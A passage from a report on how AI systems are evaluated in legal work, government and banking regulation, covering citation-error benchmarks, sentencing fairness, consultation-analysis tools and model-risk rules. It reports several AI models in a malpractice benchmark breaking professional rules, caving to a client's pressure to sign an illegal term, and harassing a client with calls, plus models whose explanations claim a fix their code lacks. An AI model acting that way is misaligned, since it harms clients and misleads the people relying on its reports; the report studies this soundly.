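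Liu and colleagues found five kinds of citation error in real court filings, and they differ in how much work it takes to detect them:

| Error | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974), which does not exist | Look up the citation |
| Mismatched name | A citation to *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Look it up and compare the names |
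| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of page 514 | Read the cited page |
| Altered quotation | Words attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* that are not in the decision | Search the decision for the words |
| Misrepresented content | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a point about defamation that it does not make | Read and understand the decision |

A lawyer with access to a legal database can tell within seconds that a case is invented. Misrepresentation of a real case takes much longer to detect, because the lawyer has to read the decision, separate what the court held from what one side argued, and check whether a later court overruled it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* proposes building these checks into evaluation by testing whether each important claim is supported by an authority that applies in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and at the right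 stage of a case. The evaluation would also count relevant authorities that the model left out.

Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, added descriptions of cases written by language models, and asked AI checkers to find the errors. The best checker, GPT-5 with access to legal databases, found 84.4% of them. It found 83.2% of misrepresentations but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Its F-score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its warnings were counted as correct. Some of the others may also have been right, since the checker found several genuine mistakes in the original briefs. Real filings probably contain fewer errors than the test set did, so an even larger share of warnings would be false.

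AI checkers do worse when the wrong case looks relevant. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that frontier models accepted 40% to 63% of citations to cases that discussed the right topic but made a different point. A law firm that uses one model to check another's citations could therefore catch nearly all the invented cases but miss many of the errors that are hardest for people to spot. The loan tool could make a similar mistake by citing a clause that sets the debt limit for a different company in the borrower's group.

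### Fair treatment in sentencing

A trustworthy system must also treat people alike when they differ only in legally irrelevant ways. JudiFair, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues describe in their survey, tests this with 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese court documents. Each version changes one characteristic, such as the defendant's sex, and keeps the other facts the same. The model proposes a sentence for each version.

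JudiFair measures unfairness in three ways. Inconsistency is how often the model's sentence changes when a detail such as the defendant's gender changes. Bias is a systematic change in one direction. If changing a defendant from a man to a woman added two months in half of the cases and removed two months in the other half, the model would be highly inconsistent but show no average bias. Imbalanced inaccuracy is whether the model's sentences differ more from human judges' sentences for one group than for another. This measure needs careful interpretation, because a model could match the judges closely by copying their prejudices.

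Fairness is only one part of trustworthiness. Others include protecting private information and refusing unethical requests, which TRIDENT tested.

### Helping people and representing clients

A legal adviser has to explain the law, ask for missing facts and help someone act, often in a single conversation. Vals AI and its partner NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on this kind of work in 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) gives the main results, and the evaluators are preparing a fuller report.

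One evaluation tested models on 504 scenarios, half of them private, covering civil law in six US states. Legal-aid experts helped develop the scenarios. GPT-5 played a person with a legal problem, and the model under test could ask questions and search the web. An automated evaluator, Decider v1.2, then graded the conversation against rubrics written by experts.

The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for directing people to a particular local service, such as a court's self-help centre. Someone facing eviction next week may need that service's telephone number more than an explanation of tenancy law. At least 70% of the final answers from 21 of the models included a national directory, which leaves users to find the organisation that serves their area.

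Vals AI set meeting 80% of all criteria as the threshold for a dependable first contact, and no model reached it. Qwen 3.8 Max came closest with 76.37%, and its lead over the next two models was within the margin of error. The results cannot show whether anyone would have found a lawyer or kept their home. They also depend on how realistically GPT-5 simulated the people seeking help. Real people may bury the decisive fact in a long story or leave it out because they don't know it matters.

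Litil Labs' *Malpractice Bench* (release paper, 8 December 2026) has models act as the client's lawyer. Each case starts with an email from the client and can run for up to 200 turns of emails, phone calls and court filings, while other AI agents play the client, the opposing lawyer and everyone else. Eleven models worked on six cases, up to ten times each, for 641 representations in total. Half of the planned runs had something wrong in the file.

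Each representation gets one of three grades:

- **Served the client:** the model did everything required and broke no ethical rule.
- **Fell short:** it did no active harm but missed at least one required step.
- **Committed malpractice:** it damaged the client's case or seriously violated professional rules.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, served the client in 26.7% of its representations, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 26.3%. With at most 60 attempts per model, these results are practically the same. They also come from only six cases, so they are weak evidence of how either model would handle other kinds of legal work.

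Reporting harm separately keeps an average score from hiding serious errors, which even the two best models made. In one case, GPT-6.2 Astra stopped its client from wrongly releasing $1.365 million, but then violated a professional rule by emailing the other side's president directly after learning that the other side had a lawyer. Claude Fable 5.2 spotted an illegal term in a severance agreement and advised the client not to sign, but when she said that money was tight, it guided her through signing.

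Litil Labs sells legal AI services, and dramatic failures attract customers. In its most striking example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called one client 173 times about a four-page agreement and tried to reach the emergency services 85 times. A law firm would learn more from seeing how human lawyers handle the same six cases, since some lawyers would probably miss required steps too.

### Invented citations in court filings

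Court records also provide evidence about legal AI. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026), a public database of court matters in which AI hallucinations played a part has 2,203 entries, and more than half of these (1,264) date from 2026. Those responsible include lawyers, people representing themselves and judges. Specialised products do not remove the risk. In one recent matter, someone admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

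These counts show that the problem is real and that checks before filing often fail. They do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If there were 100,000 such filings in 2026, 1,264 matters would be about 1.3% of them, and if there were 10 million, about 0.01%. The number of recorded matters could rise while the error rate fell, if AI use grew quickly enough.

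The count of errors is also incomplete. An invented citation is counted only if someone notices it and a court or public document mentions it. Opposing lawyers and judges now know to look for invented cases, so part of the increase may come from better detection. Misrepresented cases are harder to notice, so they are probably underrepresented.

Researchers could estimate how common citation errors are by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. That estimate would include errors made by people without AI. To find the rate for AI-assisted filings, researchers would also need to know which filers had used AI, and filers may be reluctant to admit it.

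### Does human review catch the errors?

Lawyers and officials are supposed to check what a model gives them, but they may have little time. Liu and colleagues found several lawyers who told courts they had lacked time to check their citations. People who represent themselves often cannot afford a commercial legal database, and many do not know that a model can invent a case.

Human reviewers working without AI also miss errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant had not responded. A court can then rule for the creditor by default if the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. Trained law students audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, spending an average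 of 14 minutes on each. They found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a default judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed corrections before judgment.

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the supporting passages in the case file. In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that involved searching many documents, where the assistant cut errors by up to 62%. The assistant's own accuracy did not differ meaningfully when the researchers changed defendants' names to suggest a different race or sex.

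This is good evidence that AI can improve human review when the task is a fixed checklist and all the evidence is in one file. Earlier trials that Worledge and colleagues describe showed less improvement in quality. When 59 law students used GPT-4 for legal drafting, they worked much faster, but quality changed little or not at all. In a trial with 206 law students reading legal complaints, AI highlighting cut the time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. All three trials used students, and experienced lawyers may trust the tools either more or less than students do.

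A tool can improve results on average even when its users show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendation without checking it properly. Suppose the bank's officers would catch 85 of 100 real breaches on their own, and the loan tool catches 92. With the tool, the officers accept all 92 of its correct findings and catch 2 of the 8 breaches it misses, for a total of 94. The bank is better off, but if the officers would have caught 6 of those 8 without the tool, relying on it made them miss 4.

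The design of the tool can affect how often people accept its mistakes. Worledge and colleagues cite studies in which a model's free-form explanations made this more likely, and others in which evidence that people could check made it less likely. Their assistant therefore shows the relevant lines of the case file, so the reviewer does not have to rely on an argument that only sounds convincing.

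The bank's trial period would not reveal automation bias, because the officers reach their own answers before they see the tool's. To measure it, the bank would need a second group of officers who see the tool's answer first, as they would at work, and agreements that the tool is known to get wrong. It could then compare how many of the tool's mistakes each group catches.

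## What have evaluations in public policy and government found?

Language models can sort the public's replies to a government consultation about as consistently as officials do. There is much less evidence that they give good policy advice or decide individual cases correctly. These three uses need different tests because an evaluator can check a summary against the original documents and a benefits decision against the rules, but has no similar reference for advice on which policy to adopt.

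### Why right answers are scarce

Governments seldom learn whether a policy worked as clearly as a lender learns whether a borrower repaid. Their goals often conflict. Stricter benefit checks prevent some wrong payments but also turn away people who qualify, and two experts can agree on how many cases of each to expect and still disagree about the policy. Results also arrive late. A change to early schooling may take 15 years to affect earnings, and by then other policies will have changed too.

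The people affected by a government system did not choose it. A benefits claimant has only one agency to apply to, whereas a customer who distrusts a bank's chatbot can change banks. Claimants' continued use of a system therefore does not show that they are satisfied with it, and officials have a strong reason to ask them which errors matter most.

### Sorting the public's submissions

The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its AI team built a tool called Consult that proposes a list of themes for each question. Officials edit the list, and a language model then marks which themes appear in each response. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on health and disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to 17 questions.

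The main measure was the F1 score, an F-score that gives recall and precision equal weight. If a reviewer marks themes A and C and Consult marks only A, the score is 0.67. The team also tested Consult on responses that came through a campaign website:

| Responses | Reviewers per response | Who was compared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Two | Reviewer with reviewer | 0.71 |
| Main | One | Consult with reviewer | 0.82 |
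| Campaign | Two | Reviewer with reviewer | about 0.48 |
| Campaign | Two | Consult with each reviewer | about 0.46 and 0.42 |
| Campaign | One | Consult with reviewer | about 0.86 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult agrees with people more than they agree with one another. But the scores of 0.71 and 0.82 come from different phases of the evaluation, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the two phases. Scores can differ greatly from one phase to the next. In the campaign results, when two people reviewed each response, Consult agreed with them slightly less than they agreed with each other, but its score almost doubled in the later phase.

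Reviewers also saw Consult's themes before choosing their own, and spent a median of 19 seconds on each response. Some may have accepted themes they would not have chosen themselves. This effect, called anchoring, probably raised all the scores in the table.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives a better idea of what such a tool can do alone. In its blind tests, people and the tool analysed the same responses separately. In its live tests, people corrected the tool's work:

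| Measure | Blind | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| Share of the tool's themes that matched people's | 50% | 91% |
| F1 for matching responses to themes | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Anchoring may not explain the whole gap, because the two kinds of test used different consultations and the department upgraded its models along the way. The 50% is also hard to interpret, because some unmatched themes may be real ones that people overlooked. On questions several people analysed, the tool generally agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another. This supports the department's claim that the tool sorts responses about as well as experts do once people have settled the list of themes.

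In early 2024, the Australian financial regulator ASIC had Amazon Web Services test how well Meta's Llama 2 70B could summarize submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Ten ASIC staff did the same task, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. Five assessors graded both sets of summaries without knowing that AI was involved. Staff summaries earned 61 of 75 points and the model's earned 35, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). The model came close to staff on coherence, scoring 10 out of 15 to their 12, but scored only 5 for identifying recommendations, as iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* reports.

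The scores are now only of historical interest, because the model is several generations old and the testers spent just a week adjusting it and its prompts. The blind design is still worth copying, although three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected AI was involved. The trial also shows why evaluators should count errors instead of relying on impressions. ASIC's chair told senators that the summaries were bland but not misleading, while Amazon's draft report described misleading information in some of them.

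### Which views disappear?

A tool can sort most responses correctly and still miss an argument that only a few people made. Consult's errors were mostly omissions, since reviewers added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498. The evaluation found that these corrections hardly changed the ranking of themes, but it left out of this check any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. For a question with 5,000 responses, that could exclude an argument made by 240 people.

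The team found almost the same F1 score for people who reported a disability (0.819) and people who did not (0.815). This is good evidence that Consult processes both groups' responses equally well, but it does not show whether a summary preserves a view that few people in either group hold.

Models with similar accuracy on simple labels can differ greatly in what else they report. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a proposed US rule about what shops must stock to take part in SNAP, the national food-assistance programme. All four were 93% to 96% accurate at telling whether a comment supported the rule, but the average number of themes they found ranged from 137 for Mistral Medium, the most accurate of the four, to 237 for GPT-5.4. More themes are not always better, because a model may give one argument two names. But an official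 who chose a model by its accuracy would not know that the choice affected which arguments appeared.

Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and having people read the comments on which the models disagree. This would not recover every missing view. One person labelled 40 comments and could revise the labels after seeing the models' labels. The revisions often introduced ideas that none of the models had proposed.

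The Department for Transport's tool lists rare themes separately as "golden insights". In live tests, it found 90% of the rare themes on the final list. But reviewers compiled that list after seeing the tool's version and reading a random sample of responses. If 5 of 10,000 responses make an argument, a sample of 200 has only about a 10% chance of including one, so reviewers would usually not notice if the tool missed it. People working without AI can also miss rare views. The department recommends drawing up themes from 100 to 200 responses, and a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a view found in 1% of them.

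Evaluators can get firmer evidence by planting responses that contain a known view. For example, they might add 20 differently worded responses that make the same unusual argument to a set of 5,000, then check whether the summary mentions it. Repeating this with other arguments and different numbers of responses would show how rare a view has to be before the tool omits it. Some of the planted responses should be in poor English, since a model may understand those less well.

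### Testing for political slant

A summary can include every view and still favour one side. To test for this, an evaluator can create two sets of submissions with equally good arguments on both sides. In one set, 60% of people want a tax raised and 40% want it cut, and in the other the shares are reversed. The summaries of the two sets should mirror each other. If both summaries call the same side's claims "concerns" and the other side's "evidence", the tool is slanted. For policy advice, the evaluator can attach different parties' names to the same proposal and see whether the assessment changes. The graders should hold a range of political views, because people may not notice slant that matches their own.

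These tests reveal unequal treatment, but people disagree about what equal treatment requires. If 900 people oppose a rule and 100 support it, a neutral summary might give both sides the same space, give opponents nine times as much, or give the most space to the best evidence. A campaign that sends 500 copies of a letter shows that 500 people care about the issue, though they all make the same argument. The Department for Transport points out that people choose whether to respond, so the share of respondents who hold a view does not measure public opinion. The agency should publish its definition of a fair summary before the test, so that people who disagree can object to that definition.

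### The report with invented references

Governments also pay others to summarise evidence. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte gave an Australian department a 237-page report on the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside the colleague's field. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes that discovery and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) list other errors.

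| Error | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|
| Two books by Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist | Search a library catalogue |
| An article by Carolyn Adams that does not appear to exist | Open the journal at the cited page |
| A made-up quotation from a judgment | Search the judgment for the words |
| A real article by Terry Carney with the wrong title, cited to support a principle of software design | Read the article, which argues against excessive conditions on benefits |

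Most of these checks take minutes and require no expertise. However, checking that each source exists would not have caught the made-up quotation, because the court case is real. It might also not have caught the misuse of Carney's article, although the wrong title was a warning.

In a letter released by Australia's Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said its staff had used AI to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. The employment department had agreed to AI only for analysing computer code, so even a thorough evaluation of the approved use would not have covered the use that failed. Deloitte also said that staff had reviewed the AI's output but had not caught every error. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

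Deloitte refunded about A$97,600 and maintained that its findings were unaffected. The invented sources make those findings harder to check, though they do not prove them wrong. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), a corrected version appeared in October 2025, and the department replaced it with another in February 2026. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes fake studies in another Deloitte report, a health report for a Canadian province.

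### Policy advice

Existing benchmarks mostly test whether models understand policies. *PolicyLLM* introduced PolicyBench, which has about 21,000 questions on US and Chinese policy. About 37% of them ask models to recall provisions or dates, and only about 1% ask for a decision in a realistic scenario. Eleven models from 2025 or earlier scored 46% to 59% on recalling facts about US policy and 66% to 77% on applying it. The application questions include open-ended ones, and four of the tested models graded the answers to those, so the higher scores do not show that models apply policy better than they recall it.

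*POLIS-Bench* (2025) has models find clauses, propose solutions and judge compliance, using questions generated from official policy texts. Neither benchmark tests whether following a model's advice leads to better results, so there is little evidence on policy advice.

Testing models on past policies would help only a little, since their training data may include how those policies turned out. A more practical approach is to grade the parts of a model's advice that have right or wrong answers. Experts can check whether the facts are right, whether the model left out a serious option, and whether it identified who would lose from each option. Officials would then weigh the goals themselves.

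### Deciding individual cases

Decisions about individuals look easier to test because the law sets the rules. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on two requirements for becoming a British citizen, knowledge of life in the UK and of English. The frontier models applied both perfectly, while the smaller GPT-5-nano scored 48.8% on the English requirement. The perfect scores are weak evidence that a model could decide a whole application, because a full decision also involves rules with chains of exceptions, which the test left out.

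Appeals provide harder test cases. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses hearing decisions from CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, to check whether an agency's explanations follow the law. Each record contains the agency's reasons, the claimant's objection and the outcome. But people who appeal may differ from those who don't, so an evaluator should add a random sample of uncontested cases.

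A model can also help a caseworker without making the decision. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

### Predicting the wrong thing

Agencies also use statistical models to predict which people are at risk. A model can predict its target well even when the decision depends on something else. One widely used American health algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Its cost predictions looked accurate for both Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

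In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) studied a related problem that arises when past decisions changed the outcomes in the data. Suppose a child-protection hotline received reports about 100 families with similar records. Staff investigated and helped 80 of them, and 8 of those families were reported again. Staff took no action on the other 20, and 10 of those were reported again. A model trained on all 100 would put the risk of another report at 18%, and a test on similar past data would confirm that figure. But staff need to know the risk if they do nothing, which is 50%.

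The obvious model estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome Y for a family with record X, but the hotline needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention. One remedy is to train only on families that received no intervention. This works if some families with each kind of record received none, and if the record contains everything that affected both the staff's choice and the outcome. If staff also took no action when a family sounded safe on the telephone, and the record doesn't show this, the true risk could be higher than 50%.

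Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models to write code for predictions of this kind in child welfare, health care and employment. When the instructions did not mention the problem, the code rarely handled it correctly except in employment:

| Setting | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Health care | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

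In 57% of their child-welfare answers, the newer models mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not fix it in the code. An official who read only the explanation could easily assume the code was sound. When the instructions specified the target, the necessary assumption and the method, 99% to 100% of answers were correct. The newer models almost always answered correctly when given only a description of how decisions affect outcomes.

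An agency should therefore decide what it needs to predict before it asks a model for help. Later review may not correct a bad choice. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which AI agents were randomly instructed to favour a particular outcome measure, and 92% of expert analysts chose the one their agent favoured.

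## Who is accountable for an evaluation, and what do the rules require?

Accountability means a named party must give reasons and evidence to someone who can impose consequences. A software vendor that publishes its test results is open, but it is accountable only if a customer or supervisor can question those results and act if the answers are inadequate.

In the loan example, the head of credit signs the approval and answers to the bank's board, which can withdraw the approval or replace the head of credit. The bank answers to its supervisor. The vendor answers to the bank under a contract, and the developer of the underlying model usually answers only to the vendor. An outside testing firm answers to whoever hired it. The borrower, who may lose the most, can often learn the reasons for a decision only by complaining or going to court.

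### Where responsibility falls between the parties

Suppose the tool misses a breach in March, after the developer replaced the underlying model in January without changing its name. The developer points to its terms, which tell customers to do their own testing. The vendor says its own software did not change. The bank's validation team has good results, but they are for the old model, and the testing firm's contract covered two weeks in the previous autumn. Each may be right about its own part, but nobody was responsible for noticing that the model had changed.

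| What can fall between the parties | What they assume | Who could take it on |
|---|---|---|
| A change of model | The vendor expects the bank to retest, and the bank expects the vendor to tell it | The vendor gives notice under the contract, and a named bank employee decides whether to retest |
| Performance on the bank's own agreements | The vendor leaves this to the bank, and the bank relies on the vendor's score | The bank's validation team |
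| Officers who stop checking | The evaluator tested the tool alone, and the bank assumes that officers catch mistakes | The head of credit, who controls how officers work |
| Errors found after approval | Officers report them to the vendor's helpdesk, so the validation team never hears of them | A named owner of the tool within the bank |

A contract can settle most of these points, but it cannot transfer all accountability. A bank that outsources the reading of its agreements still makes the lending decision and must answer for it.

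### What bank supervisors expected from 2011

Banks had rules of this kind long before language models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from models that are wrong or that people misuse. Bankers know it by the Federal Reserve's number, SR 11-7. It divided validation into three parts, which translate fairly easily to the loan tool:

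- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the design makes sense, for instance whether a document search can find every amendment that affects a clause.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the tool still works as intended after the bank's loans, the market or the software change.
- **Outcomes analysis:** whether the tool's findings match what later turned out to be true.

The guidance also called for "effective challenge", the banking term for independent challenge. This means that competent people who did not build the model examine it critically, identify its limits and get them fixed. The supervisors thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator who is independent on the organisation chart may still lack any of these. For example, validators lack the right incentives if their bonus depends on the model's launch, competence if they have never read a loan agreement,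 and influence if the launch goes ahead despite a serious fault they reported.

Regulators wrote SR 11-7 for models that produce numbers, such as the estimated chance that a borrower defaults. It defined a model by its "quantitative estimates", so it was never clear whether a tool that answers "breach" or "no breach" counted as a model. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that applying the old framework rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment.

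### The replacement leaves out generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the deposit insurer FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) emphasises tailoring it to a bank's size, complexity and use of models. The supervisors expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

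The guidance still includes validation and independent review. According to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but in urgent cases they may use it without validation if they add other controls. The bank or an outside party should also validate models bought from vendors. These points are not requirements, although the article describes them that way. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, states that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism".

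The three agencies also excluded generative AI and agentic AI, saying that both are new and changing quickly. The language model in the loan tool is generative AI. The bank therefore has official advice on validating the statistical model that estimates a borrower's chance of default, but that advice does not cover the tool that reads the borrower's agreement. In the same bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

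Despite the exclusion, banks still have to operate safely and soundly and obey consumer law. An examiner can ask how a bank knows that its loan tool works, and the bank has to work out for itself what a good answer looks like.

### The OCC grades scrutiny by consequence

On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework to help examiners assess how banks use AI. The term "super intelligence" comes from a recent executive order. The OCC applies it to the technologies that US law already called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the term does not indicate how capable a bank's chatbot is.

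The framework has sixteen components, including testing, documentation, vendor risk and independent challenge. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure increase. A bank may classify a use by its consequences, how much the system can do on its own and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

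Applied to the loan tool, the principle might work like this:

| Version of the tool | Why the risk differs | Evidence an examiner might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises an agreement that the officer also reads in full | The officer would probably notice a mistake | A modest test and a clear statement of permitted use |
| Returns "breach" or "no breach", and the officer usually relies on it | A missed breach can go unnoticed | Independent validation, tests with officers, and regular rechecks |
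| Freezes a credit line when it finds a breach | The borrower can suffer before anyone checks | All of this, plus human approval and a tested way to stop the tool and undo its actions |

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's components. Before deployment and after any important change, a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, which data it can reach and when a person must review or suspend it. The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may all depend on how important the use is. Monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance.

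Morrison Foerster also distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each output before anyone acts on it, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. The loan tool nominally has a human in the loop, but an officer who approves 200 findings an hour is hardly reviewing them. An examiner would need a test that measures how many of the tool's mistakes officers catch.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it. Nearly every sentence in the framework about what a bank should do contains "may" or "could". A sensible bank will probably read it anyway, because it shows what examiners may ask about.

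### What examiners ask in practice

Bank examiners started asking about AI without waiting for the framework. By June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing it in every routine bank examination, according to a Reuters story that Tolomia (2026) summarises. They asked about uses such as lending, customer verification and sanctions screening, but did not prescribe particular practices. The Daily Record (2026) likewise describes supervisors as gathering information and relying on existing frameworks instead of writing rules for AI.

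State supervisors published their questions sooner than the OCC. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an AI framework for examining state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms (CSBS announcement, carried by Targeted News Service). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and the framework gives their examiners questions, documents to request and risk tiers (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). It covers generative AI, which the federal guidance left out (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). By November state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and setting expectations for how banks document its use (PYMNTS, *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*, 2026).

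A bank's charter therefore affects which questions it can prepare for. Two banks could buy the same loan tool, and one would have had a list of likely questions seven weeks before the other.

### Light rules or firm ones?

Supporters of light rules have a good argument that models change faster than rules can. A rule written in 2023 might have required a minimum score on a benchmark that nearly every leading model now passes, and banks would still be paying to run it. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) notes that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical for this reason, although banks still have to face the risks. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners have usable tools without new rules.

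The other argument is about the burden of compliance. The OCC (2026) presented the April guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden. Even voluntary guidance can be long. The US Treasury's AI risk framework for financial firms contains 230 control objectives, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. A bank with 60 employees could spend more time completing such a framework than testing its one AI tool. Paperwork can also crowd out judgment. Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, wants examiners to put "material financial risks and substantive violations of law" ahead of concerns about process and documentation, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

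That last position is harder to defend for language models. The loan tool's missed breaches may not cause a visible loss for years, and until then the test records are most of the evidence an examiner has. If examiners treat poor records as a minor matter, they may discover a weak tool only when loans start to fail. In October 2026, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent limits on examiners' criticism because the limits could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI.

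Light rules also weaken the position of validators inside the bank. Under the old guidance, a validator who wanted three more weeks of testing could tell the head of lending that supervisors expected it. That argument is now less persuasive to a head of lending who has a launch date to meet.

Removing a rule also doesn't necessarily remove uncertainty. The article in American Banker supports dropping a framework that didn't fit but objects to putting nothing in its place, since examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its generative AI. It adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 had legally been a rule all along, even though it was labeled guidance. A bank could reasonably suspect that today's optional considerations will also come to be treated as rules.

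The new guidance is less than eight months old, too recent for anyone to know whether banks under it make more mistakes. There is still a good case for requiring banks to name an owner for each evaluation, have someone independent challenge it and keep the results, while leaving the choice of tests open. The argument that models change too fast for fixed rules applies mainly to test methods, and these duties would not go out of date when a new model appeared. They would also cost a small bank little if the effort could vary with the stakes.

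### A named manager in the United Kingdom

British supervisors have gone further in holding individuals responsible. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, sets out five principles for managing model risk at banks, including independent validation. Each bank should make a senior manager responsible for its whole model risk framework. If something goes wrong in that manager's area, regulators can act against the manager personally for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

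The statement does not exclude generative AI, and its definition of a model covers qualitative as well as numerical output, so a finding of "breach" could fall within it. However, it applies only to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate how much capital they need, and it sets out supervisory expectations rather than statute. Personal responsibility can also make managers too cautious, for instance if they reject a tool that makes fewer mistakes than their own staff.

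### The EU AI Act

The European Union has written testing duties into law. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits, and helping a court to research facts and law or apply the law to a case. For these uses the Act divides the duties between the system's provider and its deployer:

| Duty | Who owes it | What it requires |
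|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Tests before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance |
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Provider | A record of test methods, data and metrics, with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | The level of accuracy, how the provider measured it, and known circumstances that could affect it |
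| Accuracy (Article 15) | Provider | An "appropriate" level, maintained throughout the system's life |
| Use and monitoring (Article 26) | Deployer | Use according to the instructions, competent human oversight, monitoring, and logs |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and users of credit-scoring systems, among others | An account of who could be harmed, and how people will oversee the system and handle complaints |

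The signature on the test report matters because it links a named person to the result. The deployer can also hold the provider to what the instructions state. If the instructions for a credit-scoring system state an accuracy of 94% and a bank measures 85% on its own applicants, the bank can ask the provider to explain the difference.

The loan tool in the running example would probably not count as a credit-scoring system under the Act, because it reads agreements with companies, even though a wrong "breach" could put a firm's staff out of work. The Act's list includes a judge's research assistant but generally not a law firm's, because it covers systems for use by a judicial authority or on its behalf. A deployer can also become a provider. If a bank bought a general document reader and turned it into a tool for scoring individual applicants, the bank would take on the provider's duties,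 including the testing.

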